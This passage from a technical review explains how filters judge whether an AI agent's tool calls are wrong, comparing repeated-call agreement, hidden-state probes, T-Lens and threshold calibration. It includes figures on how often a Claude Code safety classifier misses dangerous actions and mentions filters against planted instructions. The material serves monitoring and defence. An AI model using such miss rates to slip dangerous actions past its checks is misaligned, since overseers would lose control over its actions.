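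The all-or-nothing rule is easier to defend when a wrong call carries a high penalty. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9, so a request that the agent gets right four times out of five falls below it. Training on all-or-nothing labels indirectly makes the filter strict, probably too strict for lookups.

### More repeats, lower starting point

The same rule complicates the experiment on the number of repeats, because each extra call is another chance for the group to fail. If calls were right 90% of the time and independent of each other, 81% of pairs would be right but only 59% of groups of five, and the unfiltered IDKS would drop from 0.62 to 0.18 although the agent hadn't changed. Real repeats are far from independent, so the drop was much smaller, about 10% by the fifth repeat on most test sets.

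As repeats were added, the unfiltered score generally fell and the filter's gain often grew. On several sets, including APIGen and Parallel, these changes roughly cancelled, so the filtered score stayed about the same from two repeats to five. Part of the growth in the gain comes from the lower starting point, so it does not by itself show that five calls give a better filter than two. A cleaner experiment would score one fixed call throughout and use the other repeats only as evidence about it.

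Broecker and colleagues compare their 10% with the results of Yao and colleagues, where some models' success fell by almost half by the fourth attempt, and suggest that models have become more consistent since 2024. The difference between the tasks seems a more likely reason. A τ-bench attempt is a whole conversation with several calls and a simulated customer whose wording also changes from run to run, whereas here the model answers one fixed request.

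### Overlap between training and testing

For every request in the four Python test sets, the training data contains five similar requests with the same functions and expected calls. The forest might therefore learn which particular requests are hard for Llama. Its features are measures of spread and probability and include no function names, which limits how much it can memorise, but the scores on those four sets are still somewhat suspect.

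The other four sets are cleaner tests. No training questions came from Java, JavaScript or Irrelevance. APIGen is the most informative, with 10,000 requests from a collection by Liu, Hoang and colleagues that covers 3,539 web services and 134 Python functions in 21 subject areas.

The filter's net gain on the four Python sets was 79 requests, or 40% of the 199 wrong groups, compared with 60% on APIGen and 42% on Irrelevance. If the overlap had inflated the results, the Python sets should have had the highest percentage. Java and JavaScript were lower, at 16% and 28%, but they have only 150 requests between them. So the filter seems to carry over to functions it wasn't trained on. It's less clear whether it carries over to new kinds of request, because APIGen's requests follow the same four patterns as BFCL's Python categories.

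### Using one model's filter on another

Broecker and colleagues also trained a filter on each model's calls and applied it to the other two models. This is possible because the forest's inputs are summaries such as volumes and probabilities, which have the same form for any model. Phi and Qwen did best with their own filters and slightly worse with the others. Llama did best with the filter trained on Phi, though the researchers acknowledge that this may be due to chance.

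Broecker and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the difficulty of a request more than the quirks of one model. If so, a shop could change its model without retraining the filter from scratch. But the three models are similar in size, and all three filters were trained on questions built from the same 1,000 items. The experiment doesn't show that a filter trained on a small model would work on a large one, whose remaining errors are likely to be subtler. Huang and colleagues tested similar measures on models up to GPT-4o and concluded that such measures are better at catching blatant errors and may miss the subtler errors of strong commercial models.

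### Comparisons the paper leaves out

The filter did better than no filter in the experiments, but they didn't test a version that uses token probabilities alone, so they don't show whether the filter needs the repeated calls. Token probabilities contributed a large part of the gain, and a single call already provides them. Ye and colleagues found no clear advantage for entropy scores based on ten samples over the summed token probabilities of one call. A trained classifier may extract more from the samples than those scores do, but only a direct comparison would settle that, and every repeated call takes more compute.

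An untrained rule, such as running a call only if all the repeats match, would have been another useful baseline. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tests a similar rule on agents that answer questions in several steps. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, which still answered 54% to 62% of the questions. Taking the majority answer gained at most 2 points. These results support using disagreement to withhold an answer rather than to choose one. They also suggest that a random forest has to beat a fairly strong simple rule. Voting can gain little when calls are highly correlated because they leave little for a vote to correct, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) explains.

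The tests used only single requests to small models. In principle, the filter could check every call in a longer task, since rewriting a call doesn't change the shop's records. But a refund that follows a mistaken lookup may look consistent, and the training data contain no calls that depend on an earlier result.

The training questions also include nothing like the broken headphones example. GPT-4.1-mini wrote each question to fit a complete call, so a well-written question includes every value the call needs. The filter might still do well when the order number is missing, because the model may well invent a different number on each repeat, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. Five refunds to five different orders would be a clear sign of uncertainty. But if the model uses a placeholder such as 12345 every time, the five calls will agree.

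## Filters that read the model's internal state

Even when a model writes the same placeholder order number in every repeat, the values inside the network may differ from those that produce a sound call. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the list. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer. A final step converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

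Unlike the "I don't know" filter, some filters read a single hidden state, so they need only one generation. None of them works with closed models accessed over the internet.

### A draft from every layer

Subramani and colleagues built MICE (model-internal confidence estimation) alongside their ETCU score. MICE converts the model's hidden states into tokens before the final layer. For example, it decodes the states after layer 20 as if layer 20 were the last, which produces a rough draft of the tool call. Drafts from the first two thirds of the layers mostly look like random strings. Later drafts are closer to the finished call, though the last layer still changes a good deal.

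A separate language model then rates how closely each draft resembles the finished call. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 31 similarity scores. MICE also uses the raw confidence, which is the product of the token probabilities in the tool's name and arguments. A classifier uses these 32 numbers to estimate the chance that the call is right. The classifier is either a random forest or a logistic regression, which multiplies the inputs by learned weights and converts their sum into a probability.

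Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on 750 requests for 50 web services, using three small Llama models. A call counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, and the models' scores imply that they got 31% to 42% of the calls right. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last three columns show ETCU, which is 0 when no calls are run.

| Estimator | Calibration error | λ = 1/9 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
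|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Raw confidence, recalibrated | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.356 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

With a low penalty, the best policy is to run nearly every call, so the choice of estimator hardly matters. With a high penalty, raw confidence scores badly, at −1.528 on Llama-3.2-3B. Recalibrating it prevents these losses, but the recalibrated estimator rarely or never rates a call safe enough to run. The forest does rate some calls safe enough, and its score of 0.024 amounts to 18 points over 750 calls, which could mean 18 right calls and no wrong ones, or 27 right and one wrong. A perfect estimator would have scored about 0.42, so the improvement is small. The forest beat recalibrated confidence by a statistically significant margin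 on all three models at λ = 1 and on two of the three at λ = 9.

The drafts seem to contribute less than the design suggests. In the forest, raw confidence was about three times as important as any other input, and a logistic regression that used only raw confidence did about as well as one that also used the drafts.

MICE also needs labelled calls. Recalibrated confidence did better with 150 or fewer, and the forest needs about 300 to do better than it. The labels should also cover the tools in use. Subramani and colleagues trained 50 versions of MICE, each without one of the 50 services, and tested each version on the service left out of its training. The forest then did no better than recalibrated confidence, and at λ = 9 it scored slightly below 0 on all three models. At that penalty, a team adding a new tool would do better to run none of the tool's calls until it had labelled some.

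The method in *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does not use drafts. ACUTE averages the hidden states of the call's tokens at one layer and passes the average to a classifier, so it needs no second model to compare texts. The paper also replaces ETCU with a score that, as *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) points out, no longer assumes that abstaining always earns 0. Each right call that runs earns 1 − τ, and each wrong call withheld earns τ. Dividing the total by what a perfect estimator would earn gives a number between 0 and 1. On tool calls from APIGen, averaged over six models and all thresholds, ACUTE scored 0.87 using a middle layer, and recalibrated confidence scored 0.78. ACUTE scored higher because it separated right calls from wrong ones better, although its calibration error was slightly worse (0.06 against 0.02).

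### Linear probes

A linear probe is simpler still. It takes the hidden state at one layer and one token and computes

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$ from labelled calls and doesn't touch the language model.

The broadest test of such probes on tool calls is by Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They ran 18 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 750 BFCL requests each, and read the hidden state at the call's last token after every fifth layer. They analysed probes only for the 14 models that got more than about 80% of the calls right. For most of these, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. The best layers were in the middle or later part of the network. Probes on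 the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion.

For comparison, perplexity, which ranks calls in the same order as the average token score AVG, had a mean AUROC of 0.62 on the smaller models and 0.80 on the largest. Perplexity is a weak baseline, and Yeats and colleagues did not test G-NLL, which did better than AVG in the earlier comparison. It is therefore still uncertain how much a probe improves on the best score based on token probabilities.

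An AUROC above 0.80 also allows many false alarms. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes on the largest models had to flag about 34% of the right ones, and those on the smaller models 50% to 60%. Suppose a large model gets 900 of 1,000 calls right. Catching 90 of its 100 wrong calls would mean blocking about 306 right ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty λ is above 306/90, or 3.4, as it might be for refunds but not for lookups.

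These figures are based on few errors. The most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, made about 66 mistakes on the 750 requests, and only about 20 of those were in the test set. Yeats and colleagues therefore also used 35,781 calls from Glaive, a collection of function-calling conversations. On those calls, probes on five 8-billion-parameter models reached AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.98.

### Which errors the probes detect

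Ordinary code can detect broken syntax, invented parameter names and arguments of the wrong type, so these mistakes don't need a probe. Plausible but wrong values are harder to catch. Most models in the BFCL test got a value wrong in about 3% to 6% of requests. On Glaive, probes trained and tested only on wrong values did slightly worse than probes for all errors, but still scored above 0.9.

Probe scores can mislead when the models being compared make different mixes of errors. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.90 to 0.95, while those on Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, which was built from the same base and tuned for tool use, scored 0.72 to 0.83. The Llama probes may have scored higher largely because 37% of that model's outputs had an argument of the wrong type, an easy error to detect, compared with 5% of Hermes's outputs. Yeats and colleagues instead present the gap as a sign that tuning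 for tool use makes errors harder to detect.

Developers cannot label every kind of mistake in advance, so Yeats and colleagues tested probes on kinds they had not been trained on. They trained probes on wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types, and then did the reverse. AUROC still exceeded 0.75 for many of the models, and was 0.05 to 0.1 higher for the largest than for the smaller ones. This suggests that the hidden state contains fairly general information about whether a call is right. Probes transferred less well to new data, and a wrong-value probe trained on Glaive and tested on BFCL, or the other way round, peaked at 0.70 to 0.75. This result and MICE's trouble with unseen services are good reasons to train on calls from the agent's own tools. All of these probes were trained on ordinary requests, and *Do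 Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) examines whether such a probe still works on hostile ones.

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, trained a separate detector for each kind of mistake. The detectors use individual neurons, the units inside each layer that contribute to the hidden state. They tested six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families.

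- For calls made when no tool fits, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.996. The detector works before the model has written anything, and as few as 2 to 16 neurons can be enough.
- For wrong argument values, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90. The detector has to wait for the finished call and needs about 128 neurons at a minimum.

Random neurons from the same layers did almost as well as the ones the detectors used, so the information must be spread widely through the network. On wrong values, the Qwen3-4B detector scored 0.886 with 330 inputs, while an ordinary probe scored 0.869 with 92,160. Running the detectors took 1.6 milliseconds per request, about 0.25% of the time the model spent generating its answer.

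The near-perfect figures for calls without a suitable tool are somewhat suspect. Ke and colleagues ran each prompt eight times and kept only those on which the model always made the mistake or never did, which removes the borderline cases. They also mixed prompts that listed no tools with prompts that listed one unsuitable tool. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B wrongly made a call on 53% of the prompts with no tools and 1% of those with an unsuitable tool, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on 1% and 23%. On either model, a detector could score well just by detecting whether the prompt listed a tool. The shop's agent always has tools, so only the prompts with an unsuitable tool resemble its work.

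The best place to read the hidden state depends on whether the model reasons before it acts. Ke and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, the hidden state at the end of the prompt was a poor guide to unsuitable calls. Average precision, which is high when the cases a detector ranks as most suspicious are errors, was 0.08 at the end of the prompt and 0.68 at the end of the reasoning. Whether the model makes a call is apparently settled during the reasoning.

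### T-Lens

T-Lens, by Malagnino and colleagues, needs no examples of wrong calls. It deals only with calls made when no available tool fits. In their example, Gemma-3-4B had to find the area of a triangle but had only a body-mass-index calculator. It called the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. The model's uncertainty about this call was unremarkable, so a filter that measured only uncertainty would have let it through.

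To measure how well the tool fits, T-Lens relies on a technique called the Jacobian lens, which associates each word in the model's vocabulary with a direction in the hidden state. Malagnino and colleagues took the directions for six words such as "irrelevant", "unsupported" and "mismatch", and subtracted those for their opposites. The result should point towards "this tool does not fit the request", but it also picks up plain uncertainty. They split it as follows:

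1. The uncertainty part is whatever lies along four directions from earlier work, for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
2. The applicability part is whatever the ten best-fitting pairs of opposites from a dictionary database can account for. Necessary/unnecessary appeared for all nine models, and compatible/incompatible for eight.
3. The remainder mostly reflects the particular words chosen at the start, and they discard it.

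When the model proposes a call, T-Lens takes the hidden state just before the answer begins and measures how closely it lines up with the uncertainty part ($u$) and the applicability part ($a$). It then adds the average entropy ($e$) of the tokens the model writes:

$$s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e)$$

Here $z$ converts each measurement into the number of standard deviations above its average on calls for requests that need a tool. T-Lens withholds the call if $s$ is above a threshold. For the triangle, applicability was at the 95th percentile, entropy at the 89th and uncertainty at the 69th, and the sum was just over the threshold.

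Malagnino and colleagues compared T-Lens with other scores on three benchmarks. RelyToolBench comes from Xu and colleagues, and MetaTool offers ten plugins at a time. The table gives the share of unsuitable calls stopped when each method blocks exactly 5% of the calls that were needed. (The earlier figures for some of these scores came from thresholds that only aimed at 5%.)

| Method | BFCL | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
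|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 56% | not given | not given |
| T-Lens | 52% | 55% | 17% |
| P(True) | 37% | 19% | 35% |
| Average entropy | 35% | 15% | 7% |
| G-NLL | 21% | 9% | 11% |

On BFCL, T-Lens performs almost as well as a probe trained on labelled calls. Its lead over P(True) is smaller across the full range of thresholds, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.82. Its performance also varies a good deal between models. With thresholds set in advance, it stopped 76% of the unsuitable calls from one version of Llama-3.1-8B but only 31% from one version of Qwen3-32B, where entropy alone did better.

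The RelyToolBench result is less reliable than it looks because most of the six models made only 6 to 11 unsuitable calls each, so a single call can change a model's percentage by about ten points. Llama-3.1-8B made 68, and T-Lens stopped 77% of them, compared with 49% for the best rival method that needs no extra model call. T-Lens stopped none of the seven that Qwen3-32B made.

On MetaTool, P(True) stopped twice as many unsuitable calls as T-Lens. Malagnino and colleagues suggest that asking the model directly about the call it proposed is a better way to judge its choice of one plugin among many. This requires an extra run of the model for every call, but the delay would matter little for a refund.

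### What the explanations are worth

T-Lens can also report why it withheld a call. It lists each measurement that is in the top 5% of its values for calls that needed a tool, so one call can have several reasons. It can also report the four kinds of uncertainty separately. On BFCL, 68% of the calls it withheld were unsuitable, compared with 21% for a filter that withheld the same number at random.

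| Reasons named | Share of withheld calls | Actually unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | 42% | 83% |
| Applicability | 58% | 76% |
| Entropy | 64% | 70% |
| Only entropy, general uncertainty or conflicting evidence | 22% | 51% |

A shop could use this to decide which withheld calls to send to staff first, since the filter wrongly withheld about half of those in the bottom row. But the percentages depend on how common unsuitable calls are. If unsuitable calls made up 2% of the agent's calls instead of 21%, the same filter would be correct on only 15% of the calls it withheld.

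The last column shows whether the call should have been withheld, not whether the stated reason was correct. Malagnino and colleagues tested the reasons more directly by editing requests to four models. Swapping the right tool for one that couldn't do the job raised applicability (higher means a poorer fit) more than uncertainty, while rewording the right tool's description changed neither much. Making a value ambiguous, as in "2 (2 or 4) nights", mainly raised uncertainty. So the two parts respond to different problems, though they overlap.

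They also rebuilt T-Lens from pairs of words unrelated to tools, such as happy and unhappy. These versions stopped 54% of unsuitable calls on average, compared with 56% for the original with the same kind of threshold. Much of what T-Lens measures may therefore be a general negative verdict, for which "applicability" is too precise a name. Splitting the original direction into parts gained only two or three percentage points on each benchmark, so the split is mainly useful as an explanation.

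T-Lens also doesn't check arguments. It should help when the agent picks the wrong tool, such as writing a refund call when a customer wants a parcel sent to a new address. But in the case of the broken headphones, `issue_refund` is the right tool and only the order number is invented. The uncertainty part might react to the invented number, but nobody has tested this.

### Access, labels and extra generations

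| Filter | What it reads | Labelled examples | Extra work for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | Every layer and the token probabilities | About 300 right and wrong calls, covering each tool | A second model compares the drafts |
| Linear probe | One layer | Hundreds of right and wrong calls or more | Almost none |
| Neuron detector | Selected neurons | Right and wrong calls from 8 to 16 runs per request | Almost none |
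| T-Lens | One layer and the token probabilities | 200 to 400 calls on requests that need a tool | Almost none |
| P(True) | One token probability | None, except to set a threshold | At least one more run of the model |
| "I don't know" filter | Text alone, or more if available | Groups of right and wrong calls | One to four more calls |

T-Lens still requires a few hundred requests that are known to need a tool, but nobody has to mark the calls as right or wrong. For a shop, this is much easier than labeling calls, because it can take ordinary refund requests from its records.

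"Almost none" holds only if the software running the model exposes the right layer. When Yeats and colleagues did their study, vLLM, a program for running open models quickly, gave access only to the last layer, so they had to pass each finished call through a second copy of the model to read the others. That is faster than generating the call again, but it requires keeping the second copy in memory all the time.

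Few studies compare reading the hidden state with asking the model again. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network on last-layer hidden states from three models, using 2,411 calls from each. They compared it with checking whether three answers to the same request agreed. The network was 86% accurate at telling right calls from wrong ones on GPT-OSS-20B, 73% on Llama-3.1-8B and 74% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Checking for agreement was about 94% accurate on all three.

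When errors are rare, a detector that rarely flags calls can be highly accurate and still miss many of them. The agreement figures for Qwen imply that only about 11% of its calls were wrong, so a filter that let everything through would have been about 89% accurate. The agreement check almost never flagged a correct call, but it missed more than half of the wrong ones, presumably because Qwen often made the same mistake all three times.

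## Setting the threshold and counting the right calls blocked

A stricter threshold stops more wrong calls but also blocks more right ones. To choose a threshold, a team needs to know how many right calls each one blocks for every wrong call it stops. Papers seldom report this ratio, but readers can often calculate it from the reported accuracies.

### The accuracy-coverage curve

Take a batch of calls with known outcomes and sort them from least to most uncertain. If the software runs them all, coverage is 100% and accuracy is the model's ordinary accuracy. Now withhold the most uncertain call, then the next, and after each step record the coverage and the accuracy of the calls that still run. Plotting one against the other gives the accuracy-coverage curve. (Many papers plot the error rate instead and call it a risk-coverage curve.)

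If the score carries no information, accuracy stays flat as more calls are withheld, because the withheld calls are the usual mix of right and wrong. If the score perfectly separated right calls from wrong ones, an agent that is right 79% of the time would reach 100% accuracy at 79% coverage.

Ye and colleagues drew these curves for their eight small models, using the version of G-NLL that counts only meaningful tokens. Withholding the most uncertain 30% of outputs raised average accuracy from 79% to 86% on Parallel Multiple and from just under 92% to 96% on Simple. Withholding 90% raised it to 93% and about 98%, respectively, so about one in 14 of the remaining calls was still wrong on Parallel Multiple and about one in 50 on Simple.

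Based on those last figures, if the shop's calls resembled Simple, the safest tenth would contain 49 right calls for each wrong one. Running them would be worthwhile only if the penalty λ were below 49. The $400 refund in the earlier example had a λ of 81, so a refund like that would not be worth running even if its score put it in the safest tenth.

### Right calls blocked for each wrong call stopped

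Suppose a filter blocks *R* right calls and *W* wrong ones. Each of the right calls would have earned a point and each of the wrong ones would have lost λ points, so the filter changes the total score by λ*W* − *R*. It pays only if

$$\lambda > \frac{R}{W}$$

This is the rule τ = λ/(1 + λ) applied to the blocked calls as a group.

The two accuracies for Parallel Multiple are enough to work out *R* and *W*. Out of 1,000 requests, the average model gets 790 right and 210 wrong. The filter lets 700 through, and 86% of those, or 602, are right. It blocks 188 right outputs and 112 wrong ones, so it improves the score only if λ is above about 1.7. With IDKS, where λ is 1, it lowers the score by 76 points per 1,000 requests, although accuracy among the calls that run rises by seven percentage points.

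The same sum for the other sets of requests gives:

| Requests | Accuracy, all run | Accuracy, 30% withheld | Right blocked per 1,000 | Wrong blocked per 1,000 | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92% | 96% | 248 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Multiple | 90% | 95% | 235 | 65 | 3.6 |
| Parallel | 84% | 90% | 210 | 90 | 2.3 |
| Parallel Multiple | 79% | 86% | 188 | 112 | 1.7 |
| All five categories | 80% | 90% | 170 | 130 | 1.3 |
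| Simple and Irrelevance | 75% | 85% | 155 | 145 | 1.1 |

The break-even depends on small differences between the published accuracies, which are rounded. Its true value could be anywhere from about 4 to 5.2 for Simple and from 1.5 to 1.9 for Parallel Multiple.

The filter caught a larger share of the wrong calls on Simple (52 of 80, or 65%) than on Parallel Multiple (112 of 210, or 53%). But because Simple had fewer errors to catch, the penalty for a wrong call must be nearly three times as high there for the filter to be worth using.

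### How far to go

The break-even figure treats the 300 withheld outputs as one block, but the first ones withheld are more likely to be wrong than the last. Going from 30% withheld to 90% on Parallel Multiple blocks another 509 right outputs and only 91 wrong ones, or 5.6 right for each wrong. With λ at 4, the scores per 1,000 requests are:

| Share withheld | Right calls run | Wrong calls run | Score at λ = 4 |
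|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 | 210 | −50 |
| 30% | 602 | 98 | 210 |
| 90% | 93 | 7 | 65 |

A team that compared only the first and last rows would conclude that the very strict filter was worth having and miss the much better one in between. The sensible procedure is to keep tightening the threshold until the next few calls it would block contain more than λ right ones for each wrong one. Malagnino and colleagues looked for this point in their test of T-Lens, counting the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Tightening the filter stopped more than one extra unsuitable call for each extra needed call it blocked, but only until it was blocking about 4% of the needed calls.

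AUROC can be a poor guide here because it covers the whole ranking, while a filter acts only on the most uncertain calls. On all answerable requests, plain G-NLL had a slightly higher AUROC than semantic entropy with structural grouping. Ye and colleagues also measured how much of a perfect ranking's error reduction each score achieved as the share of calls withheld rose from zero to 30%. On that measure, plain G-NLL scored 0.40, semantic entropy 0.43, and G-NLL restricted to meaningful tokens 0.44. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

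### When errors are rare

The small models in that study got between 8% and 21% of the answerable requests wrong. Suppose the shop has a much better agent, and only 1% of its calls are wrong. It adds a filter that catches half of the wrong calls and blocks 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 calls, the filter stops five of the ten wrong ones and blocks about 50 of the 990 right ones, which is ten right calls for each wrong one. In general, if a share *e* of calls is wrong and the filter catches a share *h* of those while blocking a share *b* of right calls, then

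$$\frac{R}{W} = \frac{b\,(1-e)}{h\,e}$$

| Share of calls that are wrong | Right calls blocked per wrong call stopped |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 100 |

Every row uses the same filter. At a 1% error rate, it is narrowly not worth using for $40 refunds, where λ was 9, but is easily worth using for $400 refunds. A shop that upgrades its model should therefore redo this calculation, since the filter may no longer be worth using.

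Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter in everyday use that misses more dangerous actions in order to block fewer harmless ones. A second model checks whether the coding agent's actions are dangerous and whether the user authorised them. This doesn't measure uncertainty, but the trade-off is the same. A quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines only the actions flagged by the first, cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

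If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would unblock about 780 harmless actions for every extra dangerous one it let through. That is worthwhile unless allowing a dangerous action is more than 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which may well be true when the action deletes a database. The estimate is rough because the test included only 52 dangerous actions.

### Tasks of many calls

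Blocking even 5% of right calls can interrupt most tasks, because an agent may make 20 calls to finish one. If each right call has an independent 5% chance of being blocked, the chance that all 20 get through is 36% (0.95^20). For 90% of such tasks to run uninterrupted, the filter could block only about 0.5% of right calls. Anthropic's first stage blocks 8.5%, and at that rate only 17% of 20-call tasks would run uninterrupted. With both stages, 92% would.

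These sums assume that each call's chance of being blocked is independent of the others. If the filter blocked every call in one task out of 20 and none in the rest, it would still block 5% of calls, but 95% of tasks would run uninterrupted. If it blocked exactly one call in every task, no task would run uninterrupted. Real blocks probably cluster in difficult tasks, in which case more than 36% of tasks would run uninterrupted, but a team can find out only by counting interrupted tasks as well as blocked calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives such a count for one customer, the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks.

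A task can continue after an interruption. Claude Code's filter returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and according to Anthropic the agent usually finds another way, so a mistaken block leads to one retry. If recovery saves half the value of each right call blocked, *R* counts for half as much, and the break-even on Simple falls from 4.8 to 2.4.

### Capping the share of needed calls blocked

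The break-even sum requires examples of wrong calls, and a shop may have very few. It can still limit the damage its filter does to ordinary business. T-Lens sets its threshold this way, using a method called split conformal calibration:

1. Collect *n* calls on requests that are known to need a tool. The filter's designers must not have used them for anything else.
2. Compute the uncertainty score of each and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
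3. Choose the largest share α of needed calls that the filter may block, and let *k* be α*n*, rounded down.
4. Use the score in position *k* + 1 as the threshold, and block any new call that scores above it.

With 300 past refund calls and a cap of 5%, *k* is 15 and the threshold is the 16th highest score. Now a new refund call arrives. If it is the same sort of call as the other 300, its score is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the combined ranking. The filter blocks it only if it lands in the top 16, so the chance is at most

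$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} = \frac{16}{301} \approx 5.3\%$$

The argument holds regardless of how the score works or how good it is. Even a useless score would satisfy the cap, so the cap doesn't guarantee that the filter catches any wrong calls.

The result depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new calls together would not change the probabilities. Calls from the same task are a problem because they tend to be right or wrong together. The shop learns much less from 300 calls across 15 tasks than from 300 calls across 300 tasks. The 5.3% is also an average over all the sets of 300 calls that the shop might have collected. For any particular set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

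A team with enough labelled right and wrong calls can choose the threshold that maximises λ*W* − *R* on held-out calls. Broecker and colleagues do roughly this, but they fix λ at 1 and choose the threshold on their training questions. They leave a more principled method to future work and expect each domain to need its own calibration.

The shop might prefer a cap on the harm done by the calls that run. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, set one by adding a safety margin to the average harm observed at each candidate threshold, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. For 20 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, the margin is

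$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of labelled calls that the threshold lets through, at most one from each task. With 300 such calls the margin is 0.094. If every wrong call counts as 1, the shop could not guarantee an error rate below 9.4% even if it had seen no errors at all. Getting the margin down to one percentage point takes about 26,500 calls, which is far more than most shops could label.

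### From curated requests to live ones

Malagnino and colleagues tested whether a 5% cap on the share of needed calls blocked holds when the requests change. When the calibration and test calls came from the same BFCL categories, T-Lens blocked 6.3% of the needed calls, slightly over the cap but within the margin of error. The calibration and test sets were not perfectly exchangeable because the researchers had kept closely related requests together when they split the data.

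They then set the threshold on requests curated by experts and applied it unchanged to requests contributed by real users. T-Lens now blocked 18.8% of the needed calls, nearly four times the target. A 20-call task would get through uninterrupted less than 2% of the time at that rate, if the blocks were independent. The other scores overshot too:

| Score | Needed calls blocked, live requests | Fully correct calls blocked | Unsuitable calls stopped |
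|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 20.8% | 17.1% | 76% |
| T-Lens | 18.8% | 14.0% | 72% |
| P(True) | 18.7% | 13.7% | 63% |
| Average entropy | 15.5% | 9.1% | 59% |
| G-NLL | 10.5% | 6.3% | 35% |

The middle column is lower than the first because some needed calls had wrong arguments and would have failed anyway, so the middle column better measures what a shop loses. T-Lens still blocked one fully correct call in seven, compared with about one in 28 (3.6%) when the calibration and test requests came from the same categories.

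Users' own requests evidently produced higher scores across the board, perhaps because people write less tidily than experts do. A threshold set on curated requests is then wrong, even if the score still ranks calls well. Repeating the calibration on recent live traffic fixes this. The shop can also track the share of all calls that its filter blocks, which requires no labels. A jump from 5% to 19% would be obvious, but someone would have to read a sample of the blocked calls to find out whether the agent had got worse or the customers had changed.

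### Separate thresholds for lookups and refunds

Ye and colleagues consider it impractical to set a different threshold for each type of request, since a filter can't easily identify the type. Setting one for each tool is easier, because every call includes the tool's name. The single-call rule, rearranged, is to run a call when (1 − *p*)λ is less than *p*. For calls that are very probably right, this means the chance of error multiplied by the penalty should be less than about 1. A filter that uses the same threshold for every tool accounts only for the chance of error.

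Zhang and colleagues simulated a set of actions of which 58% were read-only, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Ranking the actions by chance of error times consequence halved the average harm done by those that ran, compared with ranking by chance of error alone. Ranking by consequence alone led to only about 11% more harm than the combined score. The researchers chose the simulated consequences themselves and made irreversible actions several times as harmful as read-only ones, so the size of the benefit partly reflects their choices. Still, the result suggests that a team with a mediocre uncertainty score could gain a lot just by sensibly listing which tools are dangerous.

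The simplest such list exempts all lookups. If a bad lookup has a λ of 1/9, its threshold is 0.1, and few calls would fall below that anyway. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a filter against planted instructions that exempts lookups because they caused many of its false alarms. Its designers read the descriptions of 69 tools and exempted 44 that only read the user's own data. The filter still checks a tool that fetches web pages, because the address it requests can carry private data out. Claude Code's filter also skips file reads and searches.

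If 15 of the 20 calls in a task are lookups and the filter checks only the other five, the chance that the task runs uninterrupted rises from 36% to 77%. But exempting lookups makes sense only if the filter can catch a mistaken lookup when it checks the refund that follows, or if someone accepts that the filter will miss such mistakes.

Someone also has to decide which tools belong on the list. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, defines labels for whether a tool is read-only and whether its changes are destructive. An unlabelled tool counts as neither read-only nor safe, which is the cautious default. But the labels are only hints from the tool's supplier, and under the standard, software should trust them only if it trusts the supplier.

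Each separate threshold requires enough calls to set it, but a single pooled cap can hide failures in a small group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for filters that stop hostile text from changing a call's arguments. Arguments that decide where an action goes, such as a payment account, made up about 12% of the arguments in its tests. A 1% cap on failures overall would therefore permit failures in about 8% of those arguments if all the failures fell there. The shop's cap on blocking has the same weakness. If refunds are a tenth of its calls, a filter could block half of all refunds and still block only 5% of calls.

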